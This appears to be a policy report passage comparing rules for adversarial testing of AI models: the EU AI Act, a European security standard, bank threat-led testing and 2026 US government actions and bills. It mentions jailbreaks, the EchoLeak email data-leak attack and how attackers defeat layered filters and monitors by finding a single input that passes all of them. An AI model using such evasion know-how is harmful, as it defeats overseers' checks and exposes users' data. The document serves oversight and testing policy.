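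The developer must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including "conducting and documenting adversarial testing" to find and reduce systemic risks. In practice, this means testing the model's capabilities and attacking its safeguards. The developer must also report serious incidents and adequately protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attackers. The article does not require a penetration test of that infrastructure.

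It also doesn't set a minimum length for the adversarial testing, an interval between tests or qualifications for the testers. The developer's own staff can do all of the testing.

The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, fills some of these gaps. Signing is voluntary. Developers that sign can show that they comply with Article 55 by following the code, and those that do not sign must show compliance in another way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused.

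Under that chapter, signers assess four risks in particular: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; help with cyberattacks; loss of human control over the model; and large-scale manipulation of people. They agree to have both their own staff and qualified outsiders evaluate the model, and to test it with as much skill as a realistic attacker would. The code also calls for red teaming of the networks and premises where the developer keeps the model.

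A developer can skip the promised outside evaluation if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if an early search fails to find qualified evaluators. The second exception addresses a real shortage of evaluators, but the developer conducts the search. Under DORA, a bank that cannot find testers who meet the standard must still run the test, though it may hire less qualified testers if it offsets the extra risk and the authority agrees.

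Developers send the Commission's AI Office a report on each model when they release it, and further reports as the model and its risks change. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has also been able to enforce the duties. It can demand documents and, if these are insufficient, evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, using the developer's interface or the source code. It can require the developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the EU market. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

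On paper, the Commission can go beyond ordering a test and run one itself. But these powers are only four months old, and they apply after a developer has done its own testing, whereas in a DORA test the authority takes part from the first letter to the last report.

### The duty to make high-risk systems secure

Article 15 requires "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that decide who gets a loan or a job interview, to resist attempts by outsiders to change their behaviour or results. It calls for measures, where appropriate, against several kinds of attack, including poisoned training data and inputs designed to make a model err.

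It prescribes a result and does not mention penetration testing. Another article requires developers to test high-risk systems before sale against metrics chosen in advance, but a developer could meet that requirement without hiring anyone to attack the system. Developers also assess their own compliance for most of the uses on the Act's list. Careful developers will attack their systems anyway, because it would be hard to show that a system resists hostile inputs without trying some, but less careful developers could comply while doing very little.

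These duties were due to start in August 2026, but that year the EU postponed them, largely because the technical standards developers would need were late. It left the dates for general-purpose models unchanged.

| Date | What begins | Original date |
|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for new general-purpose models, including adversarial testing | unchanged |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's powers to enforce those duties | unchanged |
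| 2 August 2027 | The same duties for models released before August 2025 | unchanged |
| 2 December 2027 | Article 15 for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as credit scoring | 2 August 2026 |
| 2 August 2028 | Article 15 for AI in products under EU safety law, such as lifts | 2 August 2027 |

The developer of an ordinary email assistant may have attacked the underlying model under Article 55, but the AI Act does not require anyone to attack the finished product, because such assistants are not normally high-risk. EchoLeak, the attack that extracted company data through a single email, exploited a product of this kind.

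### A standard that covers the gap but does not bind

ETSI, a European standards body, published the technical standard EN 304 223 in late 2025 to set basic security requirements for AI models and systems. The standard uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations (Woolslayer, 2026, *Europe’s New AI Security Standard*).

The standard requires developers to test a system's security before releasing it, and the company deploying it to test it again before putting it to use. Both must publish a policy that tells outsiders how to report vulnerabilities. A major update counts as a new release, so it requires new tests. The standard recommends independent testers but does not require them, so a company can use its own staff. Models used only for academic research are outside the standard's scope.

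Even the "shall" requirements in EN 304 223 bind only those who choose to follow the standard or sign a contract that requires it. National standards bodies across the EU are due to adopt it as a national standard by late 2026, but that will not make it law. Developers who follow it are also not presumed to comply with Article 15. The Commission turned to two other standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for standards that would provide that presumption.

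Woolslayer still expects the standard to influence auditors, regulators and buyers. His employer, HackerOne, sells the kinds of testing the standard recommends, but his prediction is plausible. A company buying an email assistant could already require compliance with EN 304 223 in the contract, and the supplier would then be legally bound to test the product even though the AI Act does not require it.

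### Comparing the duties

| | DORA threat-led test | AI Act, Article 55 | AI Act, Article 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | Outside testers at least every third time, always for the largest banks; the authority can reject them | Own staff allowed; the code adds outside evaluators, with exceptions | Developer usually assesses itself |
| Realism | Secret attack on live systems, at least 12 weeks, based on known attackers | State-of-the-art methods; the code asks for a realistic attacker's skill | Must resist listed kinds of attack; no attack test prescribed |
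| Frequency | At least every three years | No fixed interval; the code ties new assessments to changes in the model and its risks | Before sale and after substantial changes |
| Consequence | Supervised repair plan, no pass mark | Commission can demand changes, restrict or withdraw the model, and fine | National authorities can order corrections or withdrawal, and fine |

The bank rules are much stricter about how to test, but the AI Act handles timing better. OpenAI published the system cards for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra two months apart. A three-year cycle would miss most models, and a 60-week process would often end after the developer had replaced the model under test. Tests of AI models have to be timed to releases and major changes, as they are under both the code and EN 304 223.

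Under DORA, the bank also selects and pays its testers, so independence differs less than the table suggests. Brundage and colleagues want stronger protections for audits of AI developers, including disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors, and terms that stop a company from shopping for a favourable auditor. They also call for research into ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they examine. DORA has not solved the problem of this dependence, though the authority's veto and its presence throughout the test reduce its effects.

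### What AI testing could borrow

Several features of bank testing would need little change for AI models. The simplest is the rule that testers attack the live system. The configuration error that spoiled UK AISI's retest of GPT-5.5 would not have mattered if the institute had attacked the version that customers used. Capability tests are the exception to this rule because they need reduced safeguards and are most useful before release, particularly for open-weight models.

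Leg-ups would make it easier to decide how much access testers should get, which is a difficult question. An AI system may have a filter on incoming requests, a model trained to refuse and a monitor on its answers. If testers spend all their time on the filter, they learn nothing about the other two. A developer could let them past it after an agreed time, and the report would record the help. Readers could then tell whether a jailbreak depended on privileged access or might be found by an outsider, which is often unclear in published results for AI models.

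Separating the intelligence provider from the testers would also be useful, because somebody other than the developer would propose the attacks. But the limit of one scenario not based on a known threat would have to be removed, because AI developers have far fewer real break-ins to imitate than banks, which have decades of them. Some of the risks AI developers must test for, such as help with a biological weapon, should also be tested before a real case occurs.

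Only part of the work would be secret. A model's answers do not depend on whether the developer's staff know about the test, but staff who watch for misuse and suspend accounts might well treat a known tester differently. Testers using covert accounts could find out how long a real attacker would go unnoticed.

The most valuable feature to copy is probably requiring a repair plan rather than a passing score. No developer could meet a rule that forbade release until every jailbreak failed, but developers could explain why an attack worked, what they would change and by when, and what risk would remain. Regulators could compare that plan with the results of the next test.

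However, the bank rules depend on a supervisor to read the repair plan and insist on it, and AI developers have no supervisor of that kind. A bank needs a licence to operate. Its supervisor already knows its systems, receives its confidential reports and deals with it year after year, so following up on a repair plan is part of its regular work. DORA assigns each test a manager and at least one alternate from the authority's staff. The AI Office can fine a developer or restrict its model, but it does not license developers, and the AI Act does not give it a role in each test. Proposals in the United States to copy the rules of other regulated industries face a similar gap.

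Publishing findings anonymously would also be harder for an AI regulator. The Bank of England can describe weaknesses across 13 firms without revealing which firm had which. There are only a handful of leading AI developers, so readers could often guess which one had a given weakness. A detailed description of a jailbreak might also help attackers before anyone had a defence. Unlike bank regulators, an AI regulator would probably have to publish less about methods and more about each developer's overall results.

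AI that banks use already has a supervisor. If an AI assistant supports a critical function, a DORA authority can approve a test that includes it, and the bank must then arrange for outside suppliers in scope to take part. That could bring an AI company into a compulsory attack test without any new law. The testers might not be ready, because DORA requires them to have experience in breaking into networks and deceiving staff, but not in attacking language models.

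## The US government's tests and export order of 2026

Unlike the EU's AI Act, no US federal law requires attack tests of AI models. On 2 June 2026 President Trump created a voluntary scheme for testing how well new models can hack. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export law to force two of Anthropic's models off the market. Critics argue that the scheme is now a form of licensing because developers can no longer safely refuse the government's requests, while the White House describes it as voluntary.

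### The order of 2 June

Trump set up the scheme through an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the civilian cybersecurity agency, CISA, 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of models' hacking ability and choose a threshold. A model that reaches the threshold is a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models qualify after consulting other officials.

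The benchmark tests a model's capabilities and does not cover its safeguards. Keeping the tasks secret prevents developers from training a model to do well or badly on them. But it also means that a developer cannot tell from the order whether its model is covered, and outsiders cannot check that officials treat every company alike.

A developer that takes part can ask whether a model it is still building would be covered. If so, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days, under rules that protect the developer's secrets. The developer and the government also choose "trusted partners", which get the model early so that they can use it to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure such as power and water.

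The 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, which may be well before its public release. The order does not specify how long the partners should have the model before the public does, and it does not assign any agency to approve the release.

A separate part of the order covers the flaws that AI models find in other software. It told the Treasury to form a clearinghouse within 30 days, in voluntary collaboration with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. If several companies point their models at the same mail server software, they may all report the same flaw, as well as flaws that don't exist. The clearinghouse coordinates the scanning, confirms which flaws are real, decides which are most urgent and helps distribute the patches. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) discussed an earlier draft of the order in *AI Governance by Phone Call*. They found it unclear why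 the Treasury should run the clearinghouse rather than CISA or NIST, and suggested that the choice might reflect Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's large role in AI policy.

The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This limits only what agencies may do under that section. A later clause preserves any powers they already have by law, including the Commerce Department's power over exports.

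### Whether the May draft was mandatory

Trump had planned to sign an earlier version on 21 May. The White House called off the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, when some company executives were already flying to Washington. According to Frazier and Rozenshtein, David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, had phoned the president that morning. He reportedly told him that people in the industry feared a voluntary review could turn into licensing and help China catch up.

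Reports disagree about what the draft would have required. The leaked text, which Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* prints in full, proposes a "voluntary framework" in which developers could give the government access for up to 90 days. The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order* instead describes a mandatory 90-day review and formal powers for the government to evaluate models, neither of which appears in the leaked text. The draft's clause against licensing is word for word the one that Trump later signed, and Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, also found the two versions nearly identical.

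The May draft was therefore voluntary, and the main change was the cut from 90 days to 30. Shortly before the planned ceremony, Steve Bannon, a longtime Trump ally, and more than 60 other conservatives had urged the president to make testing compulsory, but the leaked draft did not adopt their proposal.

Even a voluntary 90-day period would have put developers that took part at a disadvantage, because they would ship later than those that did not. Frazier and Rozenshtein also doubted that the government had enough staff to review every model. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of NIST, already had agreements to test models before release, and developers had recently released six models in three months. Frazier and Rozenshtein still thought the drawbacks were worth accepting. They warned that without an orderly process, the government would respond to the next AI-based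 cyber threat with whatever it could put together in a hurry.

The companies welcomed the shorter version. OpenAI promised early access to its covered models, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the order "gets the balance right", according to Lawfare, a legal affairs site. Anthropic called it an important step.

### The letter to Anthropic

On 12 June, before the agencies had written the framework, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to either of its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Fable 5 was available to the public, while Mythos 5 was for selected organisations. Amazon had told officials about a reported weakness in Fable 5's safeguards, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

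Under US export rules, giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country can count as an export. The letter therefore covered a Canadian engineer in Anthropic's offices as well as a customer in Toronto. It also covered foreign governments' testers, including UK AISI, which had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch.

The letter took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans.

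Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, in which the department privately tells a company that it needs a licence for particular exports. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the department has sent such letters fairly regularly to companies selling chips and chip-making equipment to China. Those letters usually name particular customers who may be helping to develop weapons of mass destruction. A letter covering every foreign national was unprecedented.

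*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department put interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the department require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

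Mayer Brown finds both grounds hard to fit to an AI model:

- The law defines technology as information needed to develop, produce or use some other item. The letter does not say what that item is.
- A customer of Anthropic sends questions over the internet and gets answers, but never receives the model. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department said that this kind of remote access to software is not an export. A bill in Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that it did not already have it.
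- The regulation on military intelligence concerns particular countries, but the letter applied to citizens of every country, including allies.

The firm accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the department a factual reason to worry about foreign intelligence services, but it has doubts about the legal method. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers. Because the department lifted the controls within three weeks, the court may never decide whether it did.

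| | Executive order, 2 June | Letter to Anthropic, 12 June |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Federal agencies; developers may choose to take part | Anthropic |
| Legal basis | The president's general authority; no statute named for the framework | Export Control Reform Act and export regulations |
| How officials select a model | Score on a classified benchmark | Judgement that foreign military intelligence might use it |
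| Effect on release | Up to 30 days' government access before trusted partners get the model | No access for foreign nationals without a licence |
| Publication | Full text published | Sent privately; reporters obtained it |

### The dispute over the letter

Anthropic replied the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), saying the letter gave no details of the security concern. In the weeks before launch, the US government, UK AISI, private testers and Anthropic's own staff had spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable 5's safeguards, and none had found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic considered the reported weakness narrow and said other public models could do the same work. It argued that recalling models for such weaknesses would force developers to stop releasing new ones.

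Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, but UK AISI's published tests support the company's last point. They suggest that if any jailbreak justified a recall, every model would be subject to recall. A more defensible rule would take into account what a jailbreak lets an attacker do, because jailbreaking a strong hacking model is worse than jailbreaking a weak one. The government has not published enough to show whether it applied such a rule.

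Officials blamed Anthropic's conduct. One told Fox Business that the company had been unwilling to address the problem and had lost the government's trust (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of export controls, told a House committee that other departments had not reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026).

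Some observers suspected that a grudge against Anthropic had motivated the export order. In February the Department of War had designated the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the Pentagon use its models for all lawful purposes. Just Security reported the speculation and pointed out that Commerce could end it by publicly explaining the threat and telling other developers what would lead to a similar order.

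### How the models came back

On 26 June Lutnick eased the restrictions in a second letter, which Axios saw. It allowed organisations on an approved list, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff to use Mythos 5. Anthropic said the organisations were American ones that run and defend critical infrastructure. Fable 5 remained restricted. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time".

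The model for selected organisations returned before the one for the public. That makes sense if the government was mainly worried about who could use the hacking ability and no longer trusted the safeguards to keep out the wrong people. But it also meant officials were now deciding which companies could use a commercial product to defend themselves.

The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored both models the next day, as it announced in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). In his second letter, Lutnick had credited the company with "significant progress" and noted its promise to work with the government on standards and releases. Axios could not establish how Anthropic had dealt with the original concern, so outsiders cannot tell whether the 18 days of controls made anyone safer.

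### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 on 26 June, the day of Lutnick's second letter. It had planned to open the model to everyone, but at the government's request it started with a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Altman called this "bad news" in a post reproduced in the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. OpenAI described the limit as a short-term step while it helped the government develop a repeatable process for later models.

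On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch. The delay was 12 days, less than half the 30 days in the executive order. But it came between release to trusted partners and release to the public, a stage in which the order gives the government no role.

The 12-day delay also did little to settle doubts about GPT-5.6's safeguards, which UK AISI had broken in every round of its tests. If the US government ran its own tests during the delay, it has not published the results.

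### The framework of August

The agencies finished the voluntary framework on time, at the start of August. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House would not say what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it.

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, asked for the documents on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on 1 September. Allen (2026) explains in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that the organisation supports rigorous safety tests of frontier models but does not trust this administration to choose fairly among companies in secret. Allen describes the framework as covering certain models whose developers keep their code private. If so, the framework would leave out open-weight models, which the government would have the least control over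 after release.

In September the two sides agreed on a narrower request. On 30 October the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity, refused to release any of the 30 records it had found. In its refusal letter, the office cited national security, confidential business information and the privacy of the president's deliberations, among other grounds. The refusal became public in early November.

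The government did have to list what it was withholding. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) goes through the list, which contains:

- the framework itself, seven pages long and dated 31 July;
- a draft of the executive order from 24 May, three days after the cancelled ceremony, which the government identified as the record covering the scheme's legal authority;
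- 28 messages to AI companies, naming the trusted partners cleared to use a covered model before release.

The messages are dated from 25 June to 17 September, so officials were clearing customers more than a month before the framework was final. The government says the partners' names come from confidential customer lists it received. This suggests that companies proposed their own customers and officials then approved them, which would give the government more of a veto than a free choice.

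The draft order is weak evidence of legal authority, since a president cannot create new powers by citing his own order. That weakness would matter a great deal if companies had no real choice about taking part, but not if they could freely ignore the scheme, because the government needs little authority to accept voluntary help.

### Whether this is licensing

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that companies had no choice but to comply with the government's requests. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an October article for Lawfare, calls the arrangement a de facto licensing system. His fuller case, in an article published by the think tank, rests on several government actions taken together. In June, the government showed that it could remove a model from the market within hours. Two weeks later, OpenAI held back a model at the government's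 request and launched it widely only when officials agreed. Officials also decide who gets early access, under rules that are not public. Conner concludes that a company that has seen all this cannot treat the next request as optional.

The argument also has support on the right. On 26 June the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) described the order as involuntary licensing in practice, and its author recalled predicting this when Trump signed it.

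The government's answer rests mainly on the order's text. The White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, repeats the clause against licensing and says that the administration does not pick "winners and losers". On this view, the letter to Anthropic was a separate decision under an existing law, prompted by a particular security risk, and it ended when the company cooperated. Conner himself accepts that another administration might legitimately have taken similar action.

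The order's text is strong evidence against the claim that it created a licence, but weak evidence against the claim that it works like one in practice. In a licensing system, a company may not sell until an official agrees, and OpenAI's launch of GPT-5.6 followed that pattern. However, critics have not shown that refusing would have brought a penalty. The Anthropic case does not settle this, because Anthropic had let the government test Fable 5 before launch, so it was not being punished for staying out of a voluntary programme, and officials say they acted because of its later behaviour.

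A developer may find this uncertainty harder to deal with than an ordinary licence. An applicant for a licence usually knows the criteria, can expect a decision by a certain date and can appeal. The European Commission can also restrict or withdraw an AI model, but under a published law that sets out the developer's duties and the maximum fine. In the American cases, the developers had to work with a classified benchmark, private letters and a framework that was still being written.

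Some of the secrecy is reasonable, because publishing the benchmark would weaken it and a list of trusted partners might help attackers choose which organisations to study. But neither is a reason for the government to withhold all seven pages of the framework, including any deadlines, appeal procedures or general description of the models it covers.

Conner asks whether the framework stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The answer also affects the quality of testing, because UK AISI, a British government body, has produced much of the best public evidence about safeguards. If the American scheme kept UK AISI from testing models before release, the public would lose such findings and get no published American tests in return.

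Conner wants Congress to consider a temporary power to restrict a model, with compulsory disclosure and review by the courts. Anthropic likewise said in June that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set by statute. Both Conner and Anthropic complain that the government acted without such a process.

### The request to pause cryptography research

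In early December, The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secret. The agency also wanted to limit further work to a small team coordinating with it, according to Digg's summary, *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026). The companies had told the government about weaknesses they had found.

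On 5 December the companies published the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), which announced no pause. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. They had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research. She argues that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay within one country or a few companies. A pause would therefore delay the people repairing the weaknesses without reliably delaying those who want to exploit them.

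The June framework covers access to models before release, so it does not apply to the NSA's request, which was about research. But the request is relevant to the dispute over licensing. OpenAI complied when the government asked it to limit GPT-5.6. If the two companies continue their research without penalty, that will be some evidence that a developer can refuse such a request.

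## Proposals to make testing compulsory in the United States

Members of Congress have proposed several laws that would require developers to have their models tested, but none has passed. The two main bills with published texts, one in each chamber, would penalise developers for refusing testing, but neither requires a model to achieve a particular result before release. A draft under negotiation in the Senate would go further and let the government block a model it judged unsafe. The chief executive of Anthropic has called for models to be certified as aircraft are, which would also make release depend on approval.

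### A duty to take part

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938) on 29 September 2025. The bill covers any AI system trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, ten times the threshold in the EU's AI Act. The Department of Energy would have 90 days to set up a testing programme. Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over code, training data and weights. The duty would start when training begins.

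The bill is unusually specific about attacks. Testers would have to use jailbreaks at least as strong as those expected in the real world, and red teams would need the skill of "sophisticated malicious actors". They would test both behaviour and capability, looking for signs that a system might deceive its operators, escape their control, help a foreign adversary build weapons or endanger critical infrastructure. The bill does not require a penetration test of the developer's computers. If the department asked for a model's weights, they could be stolen from the department's computers as well as the developer's.

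After testing, the developer receives a formal report on the risks. The bill bars anyone from releasing a covered system, including as an open-weight model, unless they are meeting the duty to take part. Violations carry a fine of at least $1 million a day. A developer complies by participating and answering requests, so it could apparently release a model while the department was still testing it, or after the model had done badly. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a stricter rule than the bill's text contains, in which developers must submit models for testing before they can sell them.

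Hawley and Blumenthal present the programme mainly as a way to collect evidence. Within 360 days of the bill becoming law, the department would send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, including recommendations on licensing. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) argues that compulsory disclosure backed by a fine is already regulation in practice and would certainly lead to more. Further regulation is plausible, since the bill calls for licensing proposals. The review also notes that the bill provides no new money. Without extra staff, the department would struggle to match skilled attackers. The bill sets no deadline for the department to finish a test.

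### Verifiers with a government licence

The *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925) would leave most of the work to private "independent verification organizations", or verifiers. A new Commerce Department official, the under secretary for AI security, would license them. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026 with four co-sponsors.

The bill uses the same 10²⁶ threshold to define a frontier model. It groups developers by size, and each group has all the duties of smaller developers plus further ones.

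| Developer of a frontier model | Size over the past three years | Main added duties |
|---|---|---|
| Any | No minimum | Publish a report on each new model no later than its release; report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework; pay for a yearly outside audit; register with the government |
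| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Hire a licensed verifier, which reports at least every six months |

The yearly audit checks whether a developer has followed its own framework. A verifier has the harder job of judging whether the framework, the safeguards and the monitoring are good enough. Under the bill, they are good enough if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A risk is catastrophic if the model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident, for example by carrying out a cyberattack without human oversight.

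The verifier sends its report to the government and the developer at the same time, which makes it harder for the developer to have the findings softened. The developer has 14 days to explain what it will fix, and the verifier then has seven days to give its opinion on whether those fixes are enough. The developer must publish a redacted version of the report within 30 days. The under secretary can order a further assessment to check the repairs. This process resembles the supervised repair plan that European banks must produce after an attack test.

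A verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk has 72 hours to tell the commerce secretary, who can suspend or restrict the model. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days. A final order requires written findings, lasts 90 days and can be renewed only with new findings. Every order must state the conditions for lifting it, and the developer can demand a hearing at which the secretary must justify the order. The letter that took Anthropic's models off the market in June included few of these protections.

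The protections have gaps. Until a final order was issued, a developer could challenge a provisional order in court only on constitutional grounds, so a suspension as short as Anthropic's 18 days might never reach a judge. The bill would also make these orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. But the June letter relied partly on the risk that foreign military intelligence would obtain the models, and officials could argue that the rule did not cover a similar letter.

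### Whether a verifier has to attack anything

The FRONTIER Act does not require anyone to attack a model. A developer's framework must explain how it assesses dangerous capabilities, how outsiders check its safeguards, and how it protects unpublished weights from theft. These subjects correspond to all three kinds of test, but the Act leaves the method to the verifier, which must submit a plan for the under secretary's approval. A good verifier would surely try jailbreaks and might commission a penetration test, but a verifier that mostly read documents could also get a licence if the under secretary accepted its plan.

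The bill would not normally cover EchoLeak, the email attack on Microsoft's assistant, because leaking one company's files does not meet its definition of a catastrophe.

The developer chooses and pays its verifier, as a bank does its testers, which gives the verifier a reason to be lenient. To counter this, the bill requires the under secretary to revoke a verifier's licence if models it verified turn out to have inadequate protection, unless the verifier had reported the problem and the developer ignored its advice. This would encourage verifiers to put their doubts in writing. Losing the licence would be the main penalty they faced, because they would be immune from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe. If only two or three verifiers existed, an official might hesitate to revoke a licence.

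The system would also start slowly. The under secretary would have 180 days to write the rules, very large developers would have a year after the first suitable licence to hire a verifier, and the first report could take another six months. If everyone used all the time allowed and the first licence was issued as soon as the rules were ready, the first report would arrive about two years after the bill became law, and leading developers replace their models far more often than that.

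The House referred HB9925 to two committees on the day its sponsors introduced it (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). In August, one co-sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, wanted a committee to take up the bill in September and add rules on containing models (Kelley, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, 2026). He was responding to a July breach involving OpenAI's models. Committees cleared 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

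A separate Obernolte bill would strengthen the government's own testers by writing CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, into law. The House science committee approved the bill in June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

### NSA review and the Senate draft

Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on 18 September 2026. It would require developers of the most powerful models to give the NSA full access to them before release, according to Mills (2026) in *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*. The agency would examine whether a model could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. This capability test resembles the one in the government's voluntary framework, but developers could not decline it. Mills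 does not mention a pass mark or a penalty.

The NSA is among the organisations best able to judge whether a model can hack. But it also breaks into foreign computers, so it has its own uses for a model that finds unknown vulnerabilities, and its review may not reassure a developer's customers abroad. Congress could reduce this conflict of interest by putting CAISI in charge of the tests and having the NSA supply expertise.

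The most forceful proposal is a bill whose text has not been published. Senators John Thune and Ted Cruz, both Republicans, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, were negotiating it in September. It would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and the developer could challenge the decision in federal court (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Under one option, the commerce secretary could demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps (Reuters, 2026, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*).

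The negotiators had not agreed on who should run the tests. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to verify and test their models. Cruz said the talks were about biological and nuclear threats. If the final bill covered only those threats, it would not apply to a model whose main danger was hacking.

Bipartisan Senate talks on AI safety had stalled by 29 September, according to Everett and Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026). A week later Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published her own principles, which include a federal role in testing (Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026).

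| | Hawley–Blumenthal bill | FRONTIER Act | American AI Security Act | Senate draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Over 10²⁶ training operations | Over 10²⁶ operations; extra duties by developer's size | "Most powerful" models, before release | Most advanced capabilities |
| Who tests | Energy Department, with outside assessors where feasible | Private verifiers with a government licence | NSA | In dispute |
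| Kind of test | Behaviour and capability | Touches all three kinds; no attack required | Capability | Undecided |
| Does a bad result block release? | No, only refusing to take part | Not by itself; the commerce secretary can suspend a model over an imminent catastrophic risk | No rule reported | Yes, if the government judges the model unsafe |
| Penalty | At least $1 million a day | Up to $1 million per violation per day; $10 million for defying a suspension | None reported | Undecided |
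| Last reported step | Sent to committee, September 2025 | Sent to two committees, July 2026 | Introduced, September 2026 | Talks stalled, September 2026 |

In September 2026, Hawley and Blumenthal were still pressing congressional leaders for a vote on an AI bill of theirs, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). Bills that have not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. Democrats won both chambers in November and will then control the committees, but a new law would still need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

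Since January 2026 California has required developers of the largest models to publish risk frameworks and report incidents, and an Illinois law enacted in July adds third-party audits, according to Mills. The FRONTIER Act would override state rules on these subjects, including the California and Illinois laws and one in New York, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office.

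### Aircraft certificates and an industry body

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has called for AI models to be certified the way aircraft are. In 2025, he had asked Congress only to make developers disclose how they test their models and reduce the risks. An American airline cannot carry passengers in a new type of aircraft until the Federal Aviation Administration has certified the design. Under a similar rule for AI, a developer could not release a model until a regulator had certified it.

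The FAA can demand this because aviation has a measurable standard. For a large airliner, a failure that would destroy the aircraft should occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Nobody could establish that by flying. By the rule of three, it would take three billion hours without such a failure, or about 340,000 years in the air for one aircraft. Engineers instead measure how often parts fail and calculate the chance that all the backups fail together. If three independent systems each fail once in 1,000 hours, they will all fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours:

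(10⁻³)³ = 10⁻⁹.

A developer can also put several layers of safeguards around a model, but it can't multiply their failure rates to get an overall rate, because the layers aren't independent when an attacker searches for one input that gets past them all. UK AISI's experts have repeatedly found such inputs. Until researchers can calculate a model's failure rate from its parts, a certificate for AI would have to be based on a sample of attacks and an official's judgement.

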